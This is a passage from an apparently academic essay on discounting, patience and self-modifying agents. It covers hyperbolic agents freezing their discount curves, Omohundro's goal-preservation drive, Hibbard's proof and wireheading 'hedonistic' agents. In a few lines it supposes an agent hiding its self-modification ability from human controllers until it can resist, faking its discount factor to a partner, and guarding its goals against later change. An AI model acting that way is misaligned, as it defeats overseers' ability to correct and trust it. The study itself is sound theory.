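A defender of Becker and Mulligan can reply that their consumer ranks combinations of c₀, c₁ and S, and prefers the one with more patience. This reply is consistent, but it makes the consumer a nested agent, which never changes its ranking of futures. The model then no longer describes an impatient person who chose to become patient.

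In *Motivation must be momentary*, an essay in Skog's honour, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2006) observes that people willing to lend at a given rate end up impoverishing those willing to borrow at it. If people could choose their discount rates dispassionately, some society should long ago have stopped discounting for delay and won out over the others. None has, and Ainslie concludes that low discount rates are hard to achieve. The case against the pill suggests another possible reason they are rare. If an impatient person would turn down a free pill, low rates could stay uncommon even if they were easy to reach.

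### Valuing patience for its own sake

Elster's second premise is that patience is good only for what it brings later. But people may also admire patience or want to be patient people. A two-step model can allow for this. The person first decides whether to take the pill, knowing that in the second step they will divide the cake using whatever discount factor they then have. They make the first decision using their present weights, plus a term for how much they value being patient in itself.

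If that term is 0.1, taking the pill is worth 2.08 + 0.1 = 2.18, which is less than the 2.34 from refusing, so the person still refuses. If it is 0.3, taking the pill is worth 2.38, and the person accepts. At 0.3 they would trade up to about 1.2 pieces of cake for the pill.

This is an exception to Elster's claim, because a person with the 0.3 term and no access to a pill wants to be patient but still eats six pieces today and three tomorrow. The model doesn't explain where the 0.3 comes from. If it reflects a belief that patient people have better lives, it counts later benefits a second time, when they should have only the weight the person gives them now. It has to reflect something the person cares about apart from the later cake, such as living up to an ideal.

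The size of the steps matters too. Suppose the pill is free and the person values the full change at 0.06. A single pill loses 0.085 by their present weights, so they refuse it. Now suppose the change is split into two pills, one raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.75 and the other from 0.75 to 1, and the person values each step at 0.03. The first pill loses only 0.028 by their original weights, so they accept it. The second loses 0.018 by their new weights, so they accept it too. A person who foresaw both steps would refuse the first, because by their original weights the two together still lose more than the person values the change. A weak liking for patience can therefore lead a person to full patience if they consider only one step at a time.

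### Fluctuating patience and quick rewards

Many people are more patient on some days than on others, and someone in a patient mood could be willing to give something up to stay patient. Suppose that on Sunday a person cares equally about Monday and Tuesday, but knows that on Monday they will give Tuesday half weight. If nothing changes this, they will eat six of the nine pieces on Monday. By Sunday's weights, that split is worth 2.89, while an even split is worth 3.01. On Sunday, the person would give up as much as 0.51 of a piece for a pill that kept their discount factor at 1 on Monday.

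But someone in an impatient mood has a similar motive. Someone who on Sunday gives Tuesday half the weight of Monday, and expects to weight the two days equally by Monday, would give up as much as 0.50 of a piece to prevent the change. A person whose patience fluctuates has a reason in each mood to make that mood permanent, so the outcome depends on which mood they are in when they first get the chance to take the pill. If they are in the patient mood, they were already patient when they chose, as Elster says.

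Ainslie gives an example in which you want a reward to move you but, within a minute or two, it may not move you enough. Suppose a bet pays ten years' income if you hold your breath until you pass out, and costs you half a year's income if you fail. You may want the prize badly and still doubt that you could resist the urge to breathe. Ainslie thinks that every plan must pass through "the narrow neck of present willingness". This doesn't refute Elster, because the prize already moves you before the urge begins. But it does show that a later reward can move you at one moment and not move you enough at the next, which gives you a reason to take precautions.

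Becoming patient might also bring benefits soon. A course in planning could come with good company or a certificate that impresses employers. If the pill tasted good enough to add 0.3 to today's utility, the person with the cake would take it, because taking it would be worth 2.38 and refusing it 2.34. But they would prefer a sweet with the same taste and price and no effect on patience, which would be worth 2.46. They would take the pill for its taste, despite its effect on their patience. Someone who instead valued patience itself at 0.3 would have no reason to choose the sweet.

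On Ainslie's view of motivation, learning to think about the future might be rewarding immediately. He holds that a distant prospect affects what people do only through the emotions it arouses now, and that a person who has what they need for a good future can enjoy a sense of wealth today. But how much someone enjoys imagining an outcome is a poor guide to how much weight it gets in their decisions. A person can enjoy daydreaming about tomorrow's cake while eating it today, and Ainslie warns that the pleasure of imagining tempts people to distort their predictions.

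### Clearer and more vivid futures

Poor foresight can look like impatience. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) study perfectly patient agents who estimate the value of later events from noisy mental simulations. Each agent combines a simulation with its prior expectations, and relies more on those expectations when the simulation is noisier. An event's true value then has less influence on the decision, as if the agent were discounting it.

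For instance, suppose the prior has mean zero and variance 1, and the noise has variance t for an event t steps away. The average estimate is then the true value times 1/(1+t), which is the hyperbolic discounting formula. If the agent could halve the noise variance, the apparent weight on an event one step away would rise from a half to two thirds.

The agent already cares fully about what happens later, and better foresight of this kind helps it get more of what it wants by its present standards, through more accurate estimates. Elster's objection doesn't apply, but the agent hasn't become more patient in the strict sense, because it gives later outcomes no more weight for their own sake.

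Galperti and Strulovici (2015), in *Anticipations and Endogenous Present Bias*, let an agent invest in how vividly it imagines its later well-being. They find Becker and Mulligan's approach convincing for two periods, where there is only one "future" to invest in. With more periods, Becker and Mulligan assume that the effect fades geometrically with delay, and Galperti and Strulovici see little reason for that shape. In their own model, well-being at date t includes the pleasure of anticipating well-being at every later date:

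U(t) = u(cₜ) + v · [αU(t+1) + α²U(t+2) + …]

where v is vividness and α is a fixed discount factor on well-being. Rewritten in terms of consumption, this is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = v/(1+v) and a discount factor per step of δ = α(1+v).

With α = 0.6, raising v from 0.5 to 0.6 raises β from 0.33 to 0.375 and δ from 0.90 to 0.96. A single investment therefore makes the agent both less biased towards the present and more patient over the long run. The agent can't eliminate the bias, because δ must stay below 1, which keeps β below 1 − α (0.4 here). Under a further condition on how saving and vividness interact, richer agents invest more, as they do in Becker and Mulligan's model.

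This investment is like a fridge if vividness lets the agent enjoy tomorrow's cake today, since the agent may already want that pleasure. But it is also like a pill, because it changes how the agent trades present consumption against later consumption. Galperti and Strulovici evaluate each level of investment using the vividness it would produce, just as Becker and Mulligan evaluate S using the resulting β. This doesn't explain why an agent that now finds the future dull would want it to be vivid.

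### Patience as a mental effort

In the models so far, an agent spends resources in advance to become more patient. Noor and Takeoka (2022) suggest in *Optimal Discounting* that people instead produce patience each time they consider a future reward. They picture a person as a series of selves, one for each period. The present self can come to care more about a later self by putting itself in that self's place, but this takes effort.

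Faced with a stream of rewards x, the present self chooses a weight D(t) between 0 and 1 for each later period, so as to maximise the sum over those periods of

D(t) · u(xₜ) − φₜ(D(t))

where φₜ(D) is the mental cost of giving the self t periods away a weight of D. Each further increase in D costs more than the last, and caring about a more distant self is at least as costly as caring about a nearer one. The present self then values the stream at u(x₀) plus the sum of D(t)u(xₜ). The effort influences this value through D, but its cost is not subtracted.

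Since neither the benefits nor the costs of different periods interact, the self can choose each weight separately. When costs are smooth and D is not at a limit, it increases D until a little more would cost as much as it brings:

u(x) = φ′(D).

Suppose utility equals money and the cost is 200D², so φ′(D) = 400D. A later reward of 100 gets a weight of 100/400 = 0.25, and one of 300 gets 0.75. Their discounted values are 25 and 225, so tripling the reward multiplies its discounted value by nine.

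People tend to be more patient about larger sums. Noor and Takeoka cite averages from Richard Thaler's survey, in which $15 now was as good as $60 in a year, and $3,000 now as good as $4,000 in a year. If utility is proportional to money, the implied weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the same as in the example.

People can therefore make themselves more patient indirectly, by raising the stakes. Suppose a person has 100 to consume both today and tomorrow, and can do one or two tasks that each reduce consumption today by 40 and increase it tomorrow by 60. With the same cost function, doing nothing is worth 125, doing one task is worth 124, and doing both is worth 141. The larger reward makes the effort of thinking about tomorrow worthwhile, and the weight on tomorrow rises from 0.25 to 0.55. Noor and Takeoka show that an earlier self who foresees this may put off two tasks so that a later self faces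 them together and does both. With a fixed discount function, a person who would not do one of the tasks would not do two.

But such behaviour is not evidence that anyone chooses how patient to be. Noor and Takeoka prove that their model fits exactly the same preferences as one in which the weight on a reward never falls as its size increases. So we can't tell from people's choices among reward streams whether they made an effort to care about the future or just respond more to large sums.

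### When effort runs short

*Constrained Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka, 2026) adds a limit, K, on the total cost of the weights a person gives to the periods in one stream of rewards. When the limit binds, giving more weight to one period leaves less for the others, so the weight on a reward depends on the other rewards in the stream.

The result can be a violation of separability, the condition that adding the same reward to two options doesn't change which is better. Suppose utility is linear, each later period has a cost of 200D², and the total cost can't exceed K = 25. A single reward of 300 two periods away would get a weight of 0.75 without the limit, but gets only 0.35 with it. The reward is then worth 106, so the person prefers it to 100 now. If a reward of 200 in the next period is added to both options, the preference reverses. The patient option now has two later rewards,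 so the effort must be split between them. The 200 gets a weight of 0.20 and the 300 gets 0.29, which makes the option worth 127. The impatient option has only one later reward, which gets the full 0.35, so the person chooses that option because it is worth 100 + 71 = 171.

Without the limit, the patient option would have won both times, by 225 to 100 and then by 325 to 200. This difference lets Noor and Takeoka infer a limit from behaviour, but only because they assume that the effort of caring about each period adds up across periods. If caring about one period made it harder to care about another, separability could fail without any limit on total effort. *An Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) bases a similar account on limited attention. Its discount factors fall when larger rewards draw attention away from smaller ones, or when a longer sequence spreads attention more thinly.

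Limited effort also changes how patience develops over a lifetime. With K = 25, a person expecting nine later rewards of 300 can give each a weight of only 0.12, while a person expecting just one can give it 0.35. Patience therefore increases with age, because there are fewer future periods to care about. Senesi's agent becomes less patient as its remaining life shortens, so the two theories make opposite predictions about older people.

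A larger capacity for patience doesn't always lead to more saving. Noor and Takeoka give a three-period case in which raising this capacity, K, for every self makes the first self save less. The first self foresees how later selves will behave, and the extra capacity can widen its disagreement with them.

### What the effort is for

In this model, the present self calculates the benefit of putting a weight of 0.75 on a reward of 300 as 0.75 × 300 = 225, against a cost of 112.5. It therefore uses the weight it is considering to calculate that weight's benefit, just as Becker and Mulligan's formula made the pill look worthwhile by using the raised discount factor to calculate the pill's benefit.

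Suppose the self must choose between 100 now and 300 next period, and initially gives the next period a weight of 0.25. It values the 300 at 75, so it would take the 100. If it made the effort to raise the weight to 0.75, it would value the 300 at 225 and wait. But a self that judged the effort by its starting weight would not make it, because it would be working to give up 100 for something it valued at 75.

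Noor and Takeoka suggest several readings of their model, and the objection is not equally strong against each. In one, people make no deliberate choice and simply feel that larger rewards deserve more patience. The objection then doesn't apply, but nobody has chosen to be patient either. In another, the person does choose to make the effort, but has already made it by the time they decide between the rewards. This explains why the burden of the effort doesn't affect that decision, but not why the person made the effort.

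Noor and Takeoka's main answer is that the present self has a "normative desire" to care for its later selves, out of moral responsibility or a sense of community with them. It also has a selfish urge, which the effort of empathy holds in check. On this account, the starting weight of 0.25 measures how much the future influences the self when it makes no effort, not how much it thinks the future matters. Raising the weight to 0.75 helps the self act on a concern it already had. Elster's point still holds, since the concern comes before the effort. But the effort is useful, because without it the concern was too weak to overcome the selfish urge.

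This way of becoming patient is also temporary. Each later self has to make the effort again, for the rewards it faces and their new delays. If caring about a reward at a given delay is equally hard for every self, the person's preferences are generally time inconsistent. The present self may work hard to care about a distant reward, save for it, and leave the money to a later self who will not make the same effort.

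## How an agent with inconsistent time preferences would rewrite itself

The person with the cake refused the pill because they would already divide the cake optimally by their present weights. That reasoning fails if someone with different weights will divide it. In Miller and Yampolskiy's 16-or-30 example, the hyperbolic agent wants on Monday to wait for the 30 units, but it can foresee that its Tuesday self will take the 16. By Monday's weights, a change that made the Tuesday self wait would be worth 2 units, the difference between 10 and 8.

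A geometric agent has no such reason to change, because its later self will rank the remaining options the same way it does now. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a self-modifying agent with a constant γ will not choose to alter its discounting. The hyperbolic agent does want to become more patient, but only from tomorrow onward.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

In 1968 the economist Robert Pollak, building on Strotz, distinguished two kinds of inconsistent agent. A *naive* agent expects to follow its current plan. A *sophisticated* agent knows that its later selves will choose by their own weights. An agent that can also bind its later selves is *committed*. To see how the three differ, suppose that on Monday the agent can give up Tuesday's choice and take 9 units immediately.

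| Agent | What it does on Monday | What it gets | Value by Monday's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses the 9, expecting to wait for the 30 | 16 on Tuesday | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 9, knowing it would otherwise take the 16 | 9 on Monday | 9 |
| Committed | Refuses the 9 and binds its Tuesday self to wait | 30 on Wednesday | 10 |

The naive agent would not rewrite itself even if it could, since it doesn't expect to change its mind.

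Strotz thought that people who know what the future holds would always prefer to commit themselves. As examples of commitment, he gave savings clubs that people join despite poor interest, and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months. He thought such arrangements were rare because people don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

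An agent that foresees its future choices but cannot commit to a plan sometimes does no better than one without foresight. Suppose an agent with hyperbolic weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ has 11 pieces of cake for three days, and eating c pieces in a day gives a utility of ln c. On Monday it would like to eat 6, then 3, then 2. On Tuesday it will instead split the remaining five in the ratio 2 to 1 and eat 3⅓, unless it has committed to the Monday plan. A sophisticated agent foresees this and a naive one doesn't, but both eat 6 on Monday. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* credits Pollak with the observation that naive and sophisticated plans always agree when utility is logarithmic. A consistent agent that gave the three dates weights of 1, 5/9 and 5/18 would also eat 6, 3⅓ and 1⅔.

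### A game between the selves

When an agent can't bind its later selves, each self has to allow for what the later ones will do. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as the game between dated selves described earlier, and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that still holds whatever has happened so far. If the game has a last step, they can find one by working out what the last self would do, then the self before it, and so on back to the start.

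Their theorem that an equilibrium always exists covers even games that never end. It assumes finitely many acts and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and an expected discounted value of everything after date t that approaches zero as t grows. To prove it, they cut the game off at later and later dates and show that a sequence of solutions to these shorter games converges to a solution of the endless one.

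The theorem doesn't guarantee that the solution is unique or good. An example is the earlier agent that counts only the present step and the next, and puts off cashing in forever while the payment rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. If it is sophisticated, the game has exactly two equilibria. Either the players at odd steps cash in and the others wait, or the reverse. A player should wait if it expects its successor to cash in, because the next payment is larger, and should cash in if it expects its successor to wait, because it gives no weight to anything after the next step.

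The agent therefore gets either 1/2 at the first step or 2/3 at the second. Here the first player can choose between the equilibria and would choose the one that gives 2/3. In general, though, Lattimore and Hutter find it unclear how the players would settle on an equilibrium, which they consider another reason to give agents consistent weights.

A sophisticated agent can also make choices that no agent with a single set of weights would make. Suppose the payment on Tuesday in the table above falls from 16 to 14. The Tuesday self would now wait, because it values the 30 at 15, so the sophisticated agent refuses the 9 on Monday. Its choice changed because an option it wasn't going to take got worse. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example to prove that an equilibrium policy is sometimes not the best policy under any discount vector.

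### Freezing the curve

An agent that can edit its own code doesn't have to bargain with its successors. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it replace the weight 1/(1+t) with

1/(1+t+m)

where t still counts steps from the present, and m is the number of steps since the change. If the agent makes the change on Monday, m is 0 that day and its choices stay the same. On Tuesday m is 1, so Tuesday gets a weight of ½ and Wednesday gets ⅓. The 16 are worth 8 and the 30 are worth 10, exactly as on Monday, and the agent waits.

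The new formula gives every calendar date the weight that Monday's self gave it, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) designs its agents this way from the start, giving the reward at each step a fixed weight whatever the current date. Some years before Miller and Yampolskiy, abramdemski (2012) predicted in the short LessWrong post *A hypothesis concerning discounting* that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would "fix its hyperbola to a specific point in time".

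An agent that could keep its preferences and simply act differently needs a reason to change them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, raise this puzzle about self-modification in general. They answer that the change itself can affect how other agents treat the agent, for instance by making its promises credible. They conclude that an agent will usually change its utility function only if others can at least partly observe the change. The hyperbolic agent has a reason to change even if no one observes it, because its Monday self can't act on Tuesday, and whatever acts on Tuesday will use the weights it has then.

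An agent that changes its weights also keeps more freedom than one that binds itself to an act. Suppose the agent learns on Tuesday that the 30 units have only a 50% chance of arriving. By Monday's weights they are now worth 5, so the rewritten agent takes the 16, which are still worth 8. An agent that had bound itself to wait for the 30 couldn't switch. Rewriting therefore removes part of what Strotz thought deterred people from committing themselves. Uncertainty about opportunities is no longer a reason to hold back, though an agent may still hesitate if it isn't sure it wants to keep Monday's weights.

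### Why the new weights are not geometric

The rewritten agent keeps counting delays from Monday, so it can be consistent without discounting geometrically. People often assume it would become a geometric discounter because Strotz's theorem picks out geometric discounting as the consistent kind, but the theorem covers only agents that restart the same formula at every date.

In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) argues that consistency depends on whether weights belong to dates or to delays, not on the shape of the discount curve. A parent planning for an eight-year-old might discount at 10 percent a year until the child is 15, and at 5 percent after that. The plan is consistent as long as each rate stays with its calendar years. It becomes inconsistent if the parent applies 10 percent to the next seven years every time they reconsider the plan. Rasmusen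 calls any discounting tied to dates "exponential", even when the rate varies. The rewritten agent becomes exponential in that sense, but it doesn't acquire a constant discount factor.

Building a successor that discounts geometrically would be a mistake by the weights of Monday's self, which are ½ for Tuesday, ⅓ for Wednesday and ¼ for Thursday. Wednesday therefore counts for two thirds as much as Tuesday, and Thursday for three quarters as much as Wednesday. A successor with a constant discount factor γ of ⅔ would take 10 units on Wednesday over 14 on Thursday, but Monday's self would want it to wait (3.5 against 3.33). A successor with a γ of ¾ would get that choice right, but it would also choose 14 units on Wednesday over 10 on Tuesday, when Monday's self would prefer the 10 (5 against 4.67). No constant γ gets both choices right.

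Strotz may have encouraged the belief. He argued that someone who can't bind their later selves ends up acting like a geometric discounter, at a rate set by how steeply their true discount function falls at the present moment. For 1/(1+t), this gives a factor of about 0.37 per step. But in his derivation, each self consumes a fixed amount during its brief turn and chooses only the timing within that turn. This leaves out the decision about how much to save for later selves, which is where the selves disagree. Strotz also supposed that upbringing teaches people to replace the discount function they were born with with a geometric one. That is a guess about how children learn, and it doesn't establish what an agent would choose if it could pick any weights.

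Financial markets can also make an agent look as if it discounts geometrically. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount future money at that rate. If the 16 and the 30 are sums of money and the rate is 10 percent a day, the Tuesday self would choose the 30 without any rewrite, because it could immediately borrow 27 against it. It would still disagree with its earlier self about when to spend the money.

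### Patience that keeps growing

When n steps have passed since the rewrite, the agent gives the present step a weight of 1/(1+n) and the next step 1/(2+n). Its discount factor for one step is therefore

(1+n)/(2+n).

| Steps since the rewrite | Discount factor for one step | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 step |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 steps |
| 9 | 0.91 | 10 steps |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 steps |

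The rewrite makes the agent more patient each day, although it never wanted to be patient and its ranking of outcomes never changes. On Monday, the agent cared twice as much about that day as about the next, but almost equally about days 99 and 100. Because the rewrite preserves those weights, on day 99 the agent will give up 100 units for 102 the next day. Without the rewrite, it would still care twice as much about the current day as about the next.

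In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) finds the growing horizon of power discounting attractive for artificial agents. The horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so the designer doesn't have to pick one time scale for the agent's whole life, as a constant γ requires. Hutter suggests that people are similar, since someone aged k rarely plans more than k years ahead.

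Like the original hyperbola, the frozen one has weights that add up to infinity, no matter how late the sum starts. A plan that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and a plan that gives 2 both have infinite value, so the agent can't tell which is better. Lattimore and Hutter's results apply to such weights only if the available rewards fall toward zero over time.

Raising the whole expression to a power β slightly above 1 repairs the fault. With β = 1.1, the weights add up to about 10.6. On Monday the 16 are then worth 7.5 and the 30 are worth 9.0, so the agent still wants to wait. A Tuesday self that restarted the formula would value the 30 at 14.0 and take the 16, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself. After the rewrite, its one-step discount factor rises from 0.47 at the start to 0.90 after 9 steps and 0.99 after 99.

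The choice of power greatly affects how far ahead the agent looks. By Hutter's formulas, an agent at a late date k places half of its remaining weight on roughly the next k steps if the power is 2, and on about the next 1,000k steps if it is 1.1.

Lamont and colleagues tested date-based weights in a simulation, using a power of 1.01. At every step, their agent could take 4 units or forgo them for six steps to collect 1,000. It took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to alternate, and finally always chose the 1,000. The weights don't explain the early behaviour, although the overall shift looks like growing patience. By the stated formula, the first 1,000 was worth 164 at the outset, against about 10 for six small rewards, so a perfect planner would have pursued it immediately. The program's approximate search may have caused the delay.

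### Which self makes the change

Each self would freeze its own curve, so the result depends on when the agent can first rewrite itself. If it can do so on Monday, it waits for the 30. If it has to wait until Tuesday, it freezes weights of 1 for Tuesday and ½ for Wednesday, and takes the 16. The two versions also disagree about later choices. Offered 10 units on Wednesday or 14 on Thursday, the agent that froze Monday's curve waits for the 14, while the one that froze Tuesday's takes the 10. Their one-step discount factors converge over time, and by day 99 they differ by only about 0.0001.

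An agent that successfully rewrites itself on Monday won't want to do so again on Tuesday, because its Tuesday self uses Monday's weights. But other agents might later offer it something in return for a further change. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants paperclips and agrees to care equally about thumbtacks in order to win an ally. A stronger agent then threatens both, and they agree to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. The agent approves each change by the goals it has at the time, yet ends up working against its original goal. To prevent this, it could have included in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that its original goals would reject. Miller and colleagues don't apply this idea to discounting, but a hyperbolic agent could protect Monday's curve in the same way.

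Inconsistency could also end in the opposite way. In abramdemski's post, the present self may stop trying to control later selves and accept their preferences, as people do when they resolve to live for the moment. The post suggests that people could settle at almost any discount factor this way. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent with a definite utility function can't, because if it were content with its later self's choices, its utility function would already rank those choices highest and there would be no inconsistency to remove. Their argument is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether people or artificial agents have such definite preferences.

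### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not rewrite itself, at least at first. The simplest is that its creators may have made its utility function impossible to edit, perhaps to keep its goals stable. In a hyperbolic agent, however, this restriction would preserve the formula 1/(1+t), and with it the agent's tendency to abandon its plans.

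The agent might also dislike changing itself. In the 16-or-30 choice, the rewrite gains only 2 units, so any dislike that outweighs this gain would stop it. Miller and Yampolskiy add that goals can conflict, and give the example of someone who is drawn to very charitable people but finds them tiring to live with. That person might not want to remove either feeling. This comparison is weaker, because freezing the curve doesn't require the agent to give up anything it wants on Monday.

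Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent could also control its later self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information, so that following the earlier self's wishes becomes the safest course. They admit that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the later self will face too many different situations for the earlier self to leave instructions. New discount weights apply even in situations that nobody foresaw, so weakening the later self makes sense only if the agent can't edit its weights.

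Two of the reasons explain only why an agent would delay the change. An agent under human control might hide its ability to modify itself until it was strong enough to resist. An agent in a race for the resources of the universe might not want to spend even a few nanoseconds on the change. But delay has a drawback that Miller and Yampolskiy don't mention. The self that eventually makes the change will freeze its own discount curve instead of the original one.

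Ordinary discounting can also cause delay. Suppose the choice is between 16 units on Friday and 30 on Saturday, and a rewrite uses up 1 unit. On Monday, a sophisticated agent can see that its Thursday self will still find the rewrite worthwhile, gaining 2 units for the 1 it uses up. Giving up that unit on Thursday counts as losing only a quarter of a unit by Monday's weights, so the agent waits until Thursday to rewrite itself. It still gets the 30, but from then on it will discount future rewards by Thursday's curve.

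Miller and Yampolskiy's last reason comes from relativity. The formula needs a count of elapsed time, and clocks run at different rates for agents that move very fast or pass near a black hole. An agent might exploit this to change how much time it experiences before a reward. If a reward 30 days away arrived after only 2 days on the agent's own clock, its weight would be 1/3 instead of 1/31. However, a geometric agent that discounted by its own clock would have the same incentive, so this problem isn't specific to the rewrite.

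In their clone example, an agent sends a copy of itself to another star, and the copy returns after 9 steps by its own clock while 99 have passed at home. The copy's discount factor is now 0.91 and the original's is 0.99, so they disagree about what to do next. The same disagreement would arise if someone restored the agent from an old backup and its step count restarted from 0. Copies of an agent with geometric discounting would still agree, because their discount factor γ stays the same however long each has been running.

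## When a self-modifying agent keeps its discount function

A geometric agent does not have the reason to rewrite itself that a hyperbolic agent has. Its discount factor could still change by accident, in return for a payment, or because the agent judges the change using the discount weights it would have afterwards.

The general argument that agents protect their goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls this protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. A change to an agent's software affects everything the agent does afterwards. A faster algorithm will help it forever, but a subtle change to its goals will make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, describes an agent that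 loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that foresaw this would refuse the change. The argument also covers discount weights, which are part of an agent's goals because they determine how much it wants a library now compared with a library later.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for having a different one. Valuing patience for its own sake is a mild case. An agent might also delete parts of its utility function to save storage, though deleting a constant γ, which is a single number, would save almost nothing. Finally, an agent might deter attacks by adopting a taste for revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and letting others see it. Visible patience can benefit an agent in a similar way, as an example below shows.

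Omohundro also doubts that locking a capable agent's code would stop it from changing itself. The agent could build a second agent to do the calculations it can't do itself. A hyperbolic agent with locked code might therefore leave Tuesday's choice to a machine that uses Monday's weights, though a geometric agent would gain nothing by doing so.

### A proof for constant γ

Bill Hibbard turned the argument into a theorem, Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*, which covers the discount factor explicitly. In Hibbard's model, a policy takes the history so far, h, and returns an act a and the policy π′ that will make the next choice. An agent modifies itself by naming a successor other than itself. The value of a policy is

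v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha)

where u(h) is the utility of the present step and v(π′, ha) is the value of letting π′ take over after the act, averaged over what the agent might then observe. The agent, written π*, always picks the act and successor with the highest value. A successor that discounts differently is just another policy it could name, and the agent scores it with its own γ.

The proposition makes three assumptions: γ is constant, the agent switches only for a strict gain, and the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. It concludes that the agent always names itself. The proof is by contradiction:

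1. Suppose that after some history the agent names another policy, π′, because this scores strictly higher than naming itself.
2. Each score is an average over possible observations, so after at least one observation π′ must be worth strictly more than π*. Call the history at that point h′.
3. At h′, both values consist of u(h′) plus γ times the value of whatever the policy chooses next. Subtracting u(h′) and dividing by γ shows that π′ makes a better next choice than π*.
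4. But π* makes the best available choice at every history, by definition, so this is impossible.

The constant γ matters in the last two steps because the agent that compares the policies in step 3 must rank the options the same way as the later self that chooses in step 4. The hyperbolic agent's Tuesday self makes the best choice by its own weights but not by Monday's, so no contradiction arises and the agent has a reason to switch. A factor that varied only with the calendar date would still cancel in step 3, because it would multiply both sides equally. The argument therefore also works for an agent that has already frozen its hyperbola. Hibbard began with a general discount function and replaced it with a constant γ to keep the formula for v simple.

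The assumption of a constant γ fixes only the weights the agent uses to compare successors. The agent can still choose a successor that acts on any other weights, so the proof doesn't assume its conclusion that the agent won't change γ. It shows that the agent never gains by choosing such a successor. Skog's free pill was a loss for the same reason.

The assumption about the environment excludes cases in which others reward the agent for its program. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 will choose tomorrow between 10 units immediately and 15 a day later. It would take the 10, which are worth 5 today. If it changed its γ to 0.9, it would wait for the 15, which are worth only 3.75 today under its current γ, so the change loses 1.25. But if a partner who can read the program pays 2 units today to any agent with a γ of at least 0.9, the change becomes worthwhile. The agent would gain even more if it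 could convince the partner that its γ was 0.9 while keeping it at 0.5.

### Three ways to judge a change

Hibbard's agent uses its current weights and correctly predicts what its successor will do. Other agents may do only one of these, or neither. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three value functions that an agent might maximise.

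A *hedonistic* agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have then. For example, a chess-playing program might discover a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. For a hedonistic agent, this replacement is provably optimal. An *ignorant* agent judges later steps by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep making the choices. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the modified policy will make the choices.

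In this model, agents change their policies and utility functions, but the discount factor γ stays fixed. Applying the three value functions to changes in γ is therefore an illustration that goes beyond what Everitt and colleagues proved. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can raise it to 0.99, and at the next step will choose between 10 units immediately and 11 one step later. It would take the 10 if it kept γ at 0.9, but wait for the 11 if it raised γ to 0.99.

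| Agent | Value of keeping γ = 0.9 | Value of changing to 0.99 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9.00 | 10.78 (11 × 0.99²) | Changes |
| Ignorant | 9.00 | 9.00 (still expects to take the 10) | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 9.00 | 8.91 (11 × 0.9²) | Keeps 0.9 |

The hedonistic agent wants to change its γ even when the change wouldn't affect its choices. If it earns 1 unit per step forever, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases its discounted sum from 10 to 100. A γ of 0.999 would increase it to 1,000, so there is no best value below 1. If the agent loses 1 unit per step, the same change lowers the sum from −10 to −100, so the agent wants to reduce γ. At zero, only the present step's loss would count. Becker and Mulligan's consumer also judges patience by the discounted sum it produces.

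These incentives arise partly because a higher γ increases the total weight. If the agent multiplies every weight by 1 − γ, the weights always add up to 1. A constant stream of 1 unit per step is then worth 1 at any γ, so the agent has no reason to prefer one γ over another. It still has a reason when the stream rises or falls. With nothing for ten steps and 1 unit per step afterwards, the normalised value is 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. With 1 unit per step for ten steps and nothing afterwards, the values are 0.65 and 0.10. The agent would therefore become more patient if it expected the stream to rise and less patient if it expected the stream to fall.

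A hedonistic agent of this kind is nested, so it can carry out its plans without regret. Everitt and colleagues count it as a failure because they measure performance by the agent's initial utility function, which they take to express what its designers wanted.

The ignorant agent has no such incentive, but it doesn't protect γ either. In Everitt and colleagues' theorem, its value is the same whichever successor it names. A trivial advantage could therefore determine its choice, such as an edit that saves a little memory and happens to set γ to 0.5. The changed agent would be just as indifferent to the next edit, so its discount factor could change a lot over many edits without the agent ever seeing a loss.

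Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the first utility function. Suppose the agent considers adopting a policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent thinks that every observation has some chance of occurring, so adopting this policy scores lower than adopting the original one, and an agent following an optimal policy won't do it. Any policy it does adopt also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. A later policy may still be set to act badly in situations that can't arise, given what the agent has done so far.

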